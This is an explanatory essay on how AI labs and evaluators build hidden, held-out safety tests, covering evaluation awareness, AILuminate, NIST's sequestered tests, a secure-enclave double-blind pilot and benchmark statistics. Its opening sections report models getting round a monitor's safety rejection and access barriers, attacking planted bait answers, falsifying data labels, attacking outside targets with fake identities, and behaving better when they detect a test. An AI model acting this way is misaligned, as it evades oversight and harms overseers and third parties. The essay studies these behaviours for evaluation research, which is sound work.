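A developer can rule out direct exposure by writing the test after the training has finished. Six days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had made in this way. Two examples concern what the model does when something blocks its task:

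- In the first, a second model has just rejected an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying something similar. GPT-6 Astra never did.
- In the second, the barrier is part of the environment, such as a message denying access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

Astra can't have trained on either test. Its low rates could still partly reflect training on similar situations, which is a legitimate way to improve if what it learned carries over to less similar ones. The same can't be assumed of later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared less than eleven weeks after Astra's, and both tests already existed while OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.2 for release.

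A third test, based on the academic hacking benchmark ExploitGym, is harder to classify. ExploitGym was at the centre of an earlier security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and placed a second copy of the secret answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of runs. Astra made no substantial attacks and solved the actual problem in 1.3% of runs.

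OpenAI states that it did not build training environments with bait of this kind, but that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This disclosure is useful because only saying whether the test was in the training data would hide that training targeted the general behaviour, even if it did not include the test items. OpenAI also points out that the test has only two planted services, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about other situations.

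Another test uses a simulated message board with instructions that encourage the model to misbehave. OpenAI repeatedly revised it to elicit bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI based those revisions mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, it fitted the test to the older model's weaknesses, and the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage. This would be the reverse of the usual adaptive overfitting, in which a developer fits a model to a test.

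### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test items secret can't prevent a model from detecting that an unfamiliar item looks like a test. Tests often have telltale features, such as a seemingly impossible task, a suspiciously convenient security hole, or simulated tools that give inconsistent answers. If the model behaves better when it detects these features, its score will be too high even if the items are new.

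OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. It uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, and suggests treating tests with a lot of it much like contaminated ones. In both cases the model has information that it wouldn't have in ordinary use. A developer can fix contamination by writing new items, but if they are in the same style, the model will recognise them as tests just as easily. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

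Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments over three days. At the second-highest reported effort setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra expressed this awareness so often and the testing time was so short.

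In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Even if Astra recognised the test in half of its runs, always wrote this down, and behaved well in those runs only for that reason, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Awareness that appears in the written reasoning therefore can't explain much of the difference, unless the runs in which Astra noticed the test were also the ones in which it would otherwise have been most likely to cheat.

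Apollo's caution is still justified, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and can do more without written reasoning. A low rate of expressed awareness would therefore be less reassuring for Astra than for an older model.

Recognition can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. In some of these attacks, it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it was sometimes right about the flaws in the simulation. If it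 attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 12% rate overstates the danger. UK AISI doesn't yet excuse the attacks on those grounds, because other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real security incidents. It is running further experiments to test this explanation.

Reading the model's reasoning shows what it considered, but doesn't prove that those thoughts changed its behaviour. OpenAI has a narrower category, "oversight gaming", for cases where the model's good behaviour seems to follow from its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI uses another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to identify these cases from the text, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish causation. A more direct test would remove the signs that the scenario is a test, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

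### Tests built from real use

The usual remedy is to make the test so similar to ordinary work that there is little to recognise. OpenAI's most developed attempt uses past tasks that its own employees gave to Codex, its coding agent. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI collects tasks for which it can reconstruct the conversation and the files, and in which the agent used at least one tool.
2. It keeps the conversation up to the last turn, and has the new model and the old one each produce a new final turn.
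3. A language model plays the part of the tools, running code in a reconstructed workspace where needed.
4. A monitor labels any misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That is a 53% reduction, though with so few flags the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications and extracted a secret token from a running service to read Slack messages. OpenAI did not use an earlier model's failures to choose these tasks, so they give a fairer comparison than the tests above. The improvement is substantial, but much smaller than the drops from 55.4% or 52% to zero on the tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour.

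The tasks were also harder to recognise as tests, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure comes from a mixture of models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain its better result.

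OpenAI prefers a different measure of realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real final turn and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This is a good result for the simulation, but GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than Astra, which may notice flaws that it misses.

The method also can't show problems that build up over many turns of a new model's own decisions, because most of each conversation comes from the original traffic. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from outside customers' work, which makes this a shifted holdout for anyone who wants to know how the model behaves in public. Realistic items like these, which come from a company's internal work, are also hard to share, so outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI chose them or whether the monitor labelled them correctly.

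## Who holds a hidden safety test and how it is run

Google keeps the prompts of its assurance evaluations away from the team that builds the model, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that. An independent evaluator could hold the prompts instead, if it had a safe way to run them. But evaluators usually test a closed model through its online interface, which sends every prompt as readable text to servers that the developer controls.

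Facebook avoided this problem in 2020 by making entrants hand over their code. An AI company is much less willing to hand over the weights of a leading model (the learned numbers that make it work), because anyone who has them can run the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading closed model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

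A company can promise in a contract not to store an evaluator's prompts, but even an honest company may break that promise by accident if stored traffic ends up in a training set. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have thought a lot about protecting developers' secrets and too little about protecting evaluators', which makes it hard to fully trust evaluation results.

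The table compares four arrangements for testing a closed model. None of them is needed for an open-weight model, since the evaluator can download it and test it in private.

| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator uses the developer's interface | Evaluator and developer | Developer |
| The developer sends the weights to the evaluator | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator |
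| Both send their material to a third party | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party |
| Both load their material into a secure enclave | Evaluator, if the enclave works | Developer, if the enclave works |

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate is probably the most developed public example of a refusal benchmark with a hidden half. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, built it with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. The model gets one prompt at a time and gives one response, and a group of specially trained language models judges whether the response is acceptable. The results determine the model's grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

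MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Judge | Result publishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to all | Open-source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

MLCommons describes the demo prompts as a random tenth of the official test. It may have meant the practice set, since the same description calls the official prompts secret. If the demo prompts do come from the official test, publishing them would inflate scores only slightly. A model that responds safely to 95% of the other prompts and to all of the published tenth would score 95.5%.

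Both the prompts and the judge are secret. A developer with a copy of the judge could run every response through it and block those it marked as unsafe. The model would then get a perfect score, even if the judge had wrongly passed some unsafe responses. Secrecy prevents this, but developers still get the judge's scores on the online practice test. They could use those scores to gradually fit a model to the judge's scoring patterns, which would also raise the model's score on the official test because it uses the same judge.

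The practice and official sets resemble A and B in the earlier comparison. MLCommons describes the online practice prompts as a random half of the full collection, so the official half should be a holdout from the same source. MLCommons expects offline practice results to be broadly similar to official results, and online practice results to be very close to them, but it gives no supporting figures.

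Such figures would be useful because the sets are large. For a model that gives an unsafe response to 5% of prompts, chance would move the gap between the two scores by only about 0.55 percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more if the sets contain near-copies. A larger gap would be good evidence that the developer had tuned the model to the practice prompts or trained on them. Both scores would have to come from the private judge, since otherwise the gap might reflect a difference between judges. The gap would not reveal tuning to the judge itself, because the same judge would mark both sets.

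Developers may not publish practice results under MLCommons' name. The rule makes sense because a company could otherwise practise many times and advertise its best result. But it means readers see the official score without the practice score. MLCommons could solve this by publishing the last practice score next to each official one.

A more basic weakness of the official test is that running it on a closed model sends the confidential prompts to the company that runs the model, because MLCommons has to reach the model through an interface or a hosting service. MLCommons plans to use "whitelisted channels", meaning agreements under which AI companies allow it to send thousands of prompts that would normally set off their abuse detection. The agreements are necessary, but they also let the company identify the test traffic. A dishonest company could store those prompts or treat them differently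 from ordinary ones, and even an honest company has to make sure that nobody does so by mistake. After the first official run on a closed model, the privacy of the 12,000 prompts therefore depends on the agreement with the company, which has now received them.

### Rotating the prompts

MLCommons holds reserve prompts for this reason. No model had processed them before the 2026 pilot described below. In April 2026, MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, a plan to replace prompts based on measurements of how well they work rather than on a fixed schedule. It is building the first parts during 2026. A prompt becomes a candidate for replacement if nearly every model handles it safely, if it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones, or if its results mostly repeat those of other prompts.

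The measurements draw on item response theory, which exam boards use to choose questions. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a model with safety level θ responds safely to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. The information one response gives about θ is proportional to a²P(1 − P). For prompts with the same a, one that the model handles safely half the time is about 50 times as informative as one that it handles safely 99.5% of the time. A set of 12,000 mostly easy prompts can therefore give little evidence about which of two good models is safer.

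These statistics can't show why a prompt has become easy. If every new model suddenly handles an old prompt safely, the models may have become safer, or the prompt may have leaked. Comparing the results with those on reserve prompts of the same kind could distinguish the two explanations. But if a model is behind an interface, each reserve prompt can be used this way only once, because sending it to the model exposes it.

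Retiring prompts also changes how many prompts cover each hazard. A hazard that current models handle well might lose most of its prompts, and the test would then miss a later model that handled it worse. MLCommons plans to recompute the balance after every change and order new prompts for any of the 12 categories that has too few. It also plans to send qualified people the responses that are difficult for its judge, which may matter more than rotating prompts. MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement between judges accounts for 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements, and fresh prompts would not reduce that disagreement.

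### How BenchRisk scores longevity

MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks, to show that most benchmarks become less useful over time. The median benchmark scores 5 out of 100 for longevity, while AILuminate, MLCommons's own benchmark, scores 75.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how much they reduce the risk of misleading their users. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead, along with 196 precautions. Each problem gets a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and each precaution lowers one or both. For example, the risk that developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand testing cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8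 = 0.24, and the benchmark gets credit for the other 0.56. The researchers add up the credits for each of five qualities, including longevity, and rescale each total to a score out of 100.

All these severities and reductions are expert judgements. A longevity score therefore describes the precautions used to protect a benchmark, most of which involve secrecy, and doesn't measure how fast its results lose their meaning. The scores of 0 to 28 for 24 of the 26 benchmarks mainly reflect the academic norm of publishing data. The only other high score is 52, for the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

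There is little evidence yet on whether the longevity score predicts anything. McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly AI systems caught up with people on seven benchmarks and found the slowest progress on the private ARC-AGI set, but they say seven is far too few for a conclusion. Progress on ARC-AGI may also have been slower because its puzzles were harder for the models of the time. In refusal testing, the 2024 benchmark that *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrote has a low longevity score of 4, yet most models did nearly as well on the rewritten prompts as on the old ones. A low score is a reason to check for inflated results, but it doesn't show that they are inflated.

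Six of the eleven people who wrote the BenchRisk paper, including McGregor, also co-wrote the AILuminate paper, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent. The BenchRisk paper marks AILuminate as a benchmark with a shared author. It marks two others the same way, and these scored 0 and 21 for longevity, so the overlap didn't guarantee a good score. AILuminate's high rank for longevity is also hard to dispute, because it hides its official prompts and its judge. Its exact score of 75 deserves less trust, because when five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions.

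### NIST's sequestered tests

A government laboratory can hold both the test data and the models. The US standards institute NIST, which also ran the hidden tests for backdoored models, has done this for many years with face recognition. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) uses NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test as a case study. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on the same "sequestered" images, which it often keeps secret even after the test. It then publishes detailed reports that cover rankings, types of error and differences between demographic groups.

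This works partly because NIST doesn't sell face recognition and any company may enter. Companies also risk much less by entrusting a laboratory with a face recognition algorithm, though it is valuable, than with a leading language model, which may have been very expensive to train and could be dangerous if stolen.

In July 2026, NIST started a wider programme on the same principle, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them in the order they arrive. Taking part is voluntary. NIST's Q&A page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, adds that NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

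Keeping test data secret doesn't stop a company from submitting many variants of a system and showing only the best, as Meta could with 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. NIST's *AITE Overview* states that results for all submitted systems go on the website with the name of the organisation that submitted them, which prevents this selective reporting. A company could still try variants privately on its own data, but that would not inflate its score on NIST's data. The leaderboard will also give a measure of uncertainty for each score.

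AITE doesn't yet test refusals or other safety behaviour. Its first three tasks involve analysing images: reading measurements from quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 test items), checking variants in human genomes (10,000), and recognising public safety events (3,000). At launch, the programme had results from a single example model. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

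It would be fairly easy to extend the design to refusal prompts, since a data provider could submit a set of prompts and a scoring rule. It is less clear whether the leading companies would submit their models. If only open-weight models took part, the programme would provide a good hidden test only for models that evaluators can already test in private.

### The double-blind pilot

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It is meant to let a safety test run without anyone holding both the closed model and the hidden prompts. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used one to test a closed Gemini model with prompts that Google never saw.

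Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave gives two guarantees. The first is privacy. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The second is that the enclave runs the program it is supposed to run. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a "hash", a short fingerprint of all the running software. In a check called attestation, outsiders can confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the one they expect.

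The guarantees aren't enough if the approved software itself sends the prompts out of the enclave. Normally each side would read all the code first, but a company may regard the code that runs its model as a trade secret. Under the proposed solution, the company can black out the secret parts, and a checking program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

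The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code for running the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
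5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

In the pilot, two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used AILuminate reserve prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and its staff judged the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for steps 3 to 7, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that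 Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The joint paper reports no safety scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure can work, but it doesn't show whether this model refuses less often when the prompts are new. AVERI could have made a good comparison, because the reserve prompts come from the same benchmark as the practice prompts. Running both sets in the enclave with the same judges would have given a score for each.

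The paper doesn't report the cost in money either. Its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an earlier NVIDIA estimate, not the pilot. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) practised the procedure with GPT-2, a very old public language model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everybody on one call, it took 28 minutes. The transfer and the test took just over one minute, and writing and approving the code took the rest. With a private model and lawyers on both sides, the approvals would presumably take far longer.

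### What the evaluators still had to trust

In Google's announcement, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such tests "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the prompts and exposing the weights. The joint paper, of which all three are also authors, is more careful. It lists several ways in which the pilot fell short of the design:

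- Google couldn't rewrite the code for Gemini to use only open-source parts, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but can't rebuild it themselves and confirm that they get the same fingerprint, because the build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

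The last of these seems the most important. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. The cloud company usually has little interest in the data, but here it belonged to the model's owner, the one party the prompts had to be hidden from. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA did the checking, so neither the evaluator nor the model's owner controlled it. A future test could copy that arrangement. Google might not like putting Gemini's weights on a competitor's computers, but doing so should be safe if the enclave works as described.

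None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. To do so, it would have had to misuse its own security products and risk serious damage to its reputation, all to see some prompts for a model it had released in 2025. The pilot made an accidental leak, which is probably the more common kind, much less likely than if the prompts had been sent through an ordinary interface. The remaining doubts matter more for a test that decides whether a company may release a model.

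The evaluator also can't use the enclave to confirm that the uploaded model is the one customers use, because the evaluator never sees the weights and a company could upload a more cautious version. As a simple check, the evaluator could send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public product and see whether the answers match closely. Even if they do, the product may have filters that the enclave version lacks, in which case the test would measure only part of the system.

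Secrecy in both directions also disadvantages the developer. If Google sees none of the responses, it can't fix the particular failures or dispute a verdict it thinks is wrong. The two sides can agree to release more, but Google learns something about the prompts from every detail, as it does from the findings of its internal evaluators.

Larger models will be harder to test this way, because the leading models need many processors, while Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, fits on one. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as the next step. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model, and earlier kinds of enclave had similar weaknesses. The US government is still interested, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research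 agreement in March, five months before Google's announcement.

### Whether outsiders can trust a test they can't read

All these arrangements protect the prompts, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-copies in AdvBench because anyone can download it. With a secret set, readers depend on the organiser to look for mistakes and admit them.

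Published accounts seem to disagree about who wrote AILuminate's 24,000 prompts. MLCommons says people wrote them, but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce test data. The difference could matter because a model may find it easier or harder to handle prompts that it or a related model wrote. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as people editing a model's drafts, but outsiders can't check the official prompts to find out.

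Conflicts of interest are a second worry. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Its test tasks may resemble the data it has sold, so its customers could have an advantage even if no test item leaks. The AILuminate paper has authors from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, and one of the three chairs works at Google. To limit this risk, MLCommons has contractors write the prompts under confidentiality agreements and does not share them widely with the working groups. The overlaps are hard to avoid because few people have the necessary expertise.

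Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's prompts, correct answers and scoring rules private, while publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this proposal on the SAT, the American university admission test. The College Board keeps current SAT questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They argue that an AI test needs stricter secrecy than the SAT because a student forgets most of the questions, while an AI company's servers can store every one.

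This division is sensible, but Truong and colleagues apply it inconsistently to scoring rules. They first count them as content, which should be private, and later say that a public design should include scoring criteria. For refusal tests, it is better to make the criteria public. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives half a point for an evasive answer, and a reader who didn't know that could easily misunderstand its scores. MLCommons uses a workable compromise for AILuminate, publishing the written standard for what counts as a violation but keeping secret the judge that applies it.

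The public design should also include evidence that the test works. For the SAT, that evidence is the link between scores and students' later grades. A refusal benchmark would need something similar, such as a study of whether models that score better on it give fewer harmful answers in real use. Without that, readers can learn from a published list of hazard categories what the organiser meant to measure, but not whether the test measures it.

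### The economic argument for secrecy

Truong and colleagues use economic models to argue for keeping test content private. In these models, an organiser sets a test and a developer then decides where to spend its effort. Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of prompts about weapons and 80% about self-harm, and the developer has time to add ten percentage points in total. If it knows that weapons count for 60% of the score, it will work only on weapons and score 86, rather than the 85 an even split would give. If the organiser says only that one of the two subjects will count for 60%, each with equal probability, working only on weapons gives 86 or 84, while an even split gives 85 for certain. A risk-averse developer will choose the even split, and the model will improve on both subjects.

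The example also assumes that the developer dislikes risk. The average score is 85 either way, so a developer that doesn't mind risk has no reason to change its plans. The theoretical result that Truong and colleagues cite, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, likewise holds only if the developer is averse to risk and knows better than the organiser which subjects it finds easy. In other models, openness works better because people who know the criteria may make real improvements. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that whether openness is better depends on whether developers respond by gaming the test or by improving.

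For safety tests, this seems to support hiding the individual prompts more than hiding the subjects, since work on a whole subject probably improves safety more than training on the test prompts does. The economic models also assume that the organiser is honest, so they can't address the concern about conflicts of interest.

### FrontierMath and the question of access

That worry became a public dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps private. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI admitted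 that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping some back as a holdout set.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The low score could have several explanations other than OpenAI's access to some of the problems before its own test in December. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its version use much more computing on each problem, and Epoch AI used a later edition of the benchmark with more problems. To find out whether access had helped, Epoch AI would have needed to run one fixed version of o3, with the same settings, on problems OpenAI had seen and on similar ones it hadn't.

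When readers first saw a striking score on FrontierMath, a private test, they didn't know that the company behind the score could read most of it. That was a bigger problem than the funding, since somebody has to pay for a benchmark and AI companies have the money. OpenMined lists Google among the early funders and supporters of the software that later protected prompts from Google, so readers can take that into account. Publishing the design, in Truong and colleagues' sense, wouldn't necessarily have told FrontierMath's readers about the company's access. The organiser of a hidden test should therefore also publish who paid for it, who has seen which items, and which models have already processed them.

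An outside auditor could check the parts that have to stay secret. The auditor might read a random sample of the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, or run an approved program on all of them inside a secure enclave and publish only the totals. The program could count near-copies, or test whether a classifier can distinguish reserve prompts from used ones. It couldn't tell a dangerous prompt about a medicine from a patient's ordinary question, so a person employed by neither the organiser nor the AI company would still need to read at least some of the prompts.

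## Designing a held-out safety test

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator wants to know how often a company's chatbot refuses harmful requests, and whether its score on a published list of prompts carries over to prompts the company has never seen. The refusal benchmark below would measure both. Its numbers are invented, except those calculated with a standard formula.

The evaluator first publishes its scoring rules. A response to a harmful prompt fails if it gives any help that the rules forbid, even if it also contains a warning. A response to a harmless prompt fails if it doesn't do what the user asked. The evaluator tests the chatbot with the same filters that customers get, to find out what the product does.

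### Five sets of prompts

Each set has 1,800 harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless ones, which makes 18,000 in all. AILuminate, by comparison, has 24,000.

| Set | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice set | Ten common topics, in plain English | Everyone |
| Same-source holdout | The same ten topics, in plain English | The evaluator |
| Shifted holdout | New topics, languages or styles | The evaluator |
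| Same-source reserve | As in the same-source holdout | The evaluator |
| Shifted reserve | Further new topics, languages and styles | The evaluator |

The practice set is public so that developers can test against it while they work and outsiders can look for mistakes in the prompts. The evaluator has to assume that some developers will train on it. A canary string is a unique line of text that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it, but it helps only if they search for the string.

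In the earlier comparison of A, B and C, the practice set gives A, the same-source holdout gives B and the shifted holdout gives C.

The shifted holdout has three blocks of 600 harmful prompts, each differing from the practice set in one way. One block has new topics in plain English, one has the old topics in other languages, and one has the old topics in styles such as role play or long business documents. Changing one thing at a time avoids the problem with the internet videos in the 2020 deepfake contest, which differed in many ways at once, but it misses weaknesses that appear only when changes are combined. The language block is included because safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government evaluators agree on this point.

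Every harmful prompt has a harmless twin that shares its topic and many of its words. A writer might pair "Write a message that will frighten my ex into meeting me" with "Write a message telling my ex to stop contacting me". A chatbot that refuses everything about former partners would correctly refuse the first prompt but fail the second. Each set needs its own twins because a chatbot may handle familiar topics well but refuse almost anything unfamiliar.

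### Splitting by source

Splitting one pool of prompts at random is the easy way to make a holdout, but if the pool contains families of near-copies, the split will almost always put members of the same family in both halves. For a family of six, with each member equally likely to land in either half, the chance of this is 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 97%. A chatbot trained on the practice prompts will then have seen near-copies of most of the holdout prompts.

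Even with near-copies removed, a random split gives both halves the same mix of topics, languages and styles. If nobody wrote a Khmer prompt, neither half has one. A chatbot could refuse 95% of the harmful prompts in both halves but only 60% of harmful prompts in Khmer, and the split would show no gap. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) favors "novelty-centric" tests, in which no test item may be too similar to any training item, over random splits of this kind. A safety evaluation needs something close to both kinds of test, since evaluators using novel items alone can't tell overfitting from the effect of a change in content.

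The evaluator can build the three same-source sets as follows:

1. It recruits 270 writers from one pool, gives them the same instructions, and has them all work during the same weeks. Each writes two pairs of prompts on each of the ten topics, and notes any template, news story or older prompt that they started from.
2. A program compares all the prompts and flags those with similar wording or meaning. A person checks the doubtful cases.
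3. When two writers have produced near-copies or used the same template, the evaluator keeps one pair and asks for a replacement. Otherwise it would have to put both writers in the same set, and a few popular ideas could tie most of the writers together.
4. It assigns 90 writers at random to each set, with all their prompts.

Keeping each writer in one set prevents the chatbot from doing better on the holdout because it learned a writer's habits during practice. Random assignment also means that the sets differ in difficulty only by chance. A holdout written a year later by other people could also differ in difficulty because of who wrote it and when.

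Another 180 writers produce the shifted holdout and its reserve, with 30 writers in each block. At 15 minutes a pair, writing the 9,000 pairs would take 2,250 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. Recruiting 450 people may be harder than the writing.

Before publishing anything, the evaluator runs a few downloadable models on every set, on its own computers. Nobody has tuned these reference models to the benchmark, so their scores show whether one set is harder than another.

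### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference that the evaluator needs to detect. For two separate sets with true refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, so it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none.

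| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 87% | 1,800 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 |

The evaluator chooses 1,800 because a three-point gap seems worth knowing about and a one-point gap isn't worth eight times the work.

Comparing two chatbots takes fewer prompts if both get the same ones, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. If one refuses 90% and the other 87%, and they differ on 9% of prompts, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the gap in refusal rates.

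A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's performance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, uses the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so there may be no reason to think that a model that gets 87 right is better. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. With 1,800 unrelated prompts per set, the intervals for 90% and 87.6% overlap, yet chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

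A perfect score also needs a margin of error. If a chatbot refuses all of 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures. If the chatbot gets a million such requests a month, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a thousand harmful answers a month.

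All these figures assume unrelated prompts. Prompts that share a template or a writer count for less, because a chatbot tends to treat them alike. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then n prompts are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unrelated ones. Suppose the evaluator had written 300 prompts and had a language model reword each one until it had 1,800, in groups of six. With a correlation of 0.3, these would be worth 720. The effect on a perfect score can be more serious. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates and the chatbot treats all prompts from a template alike, a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

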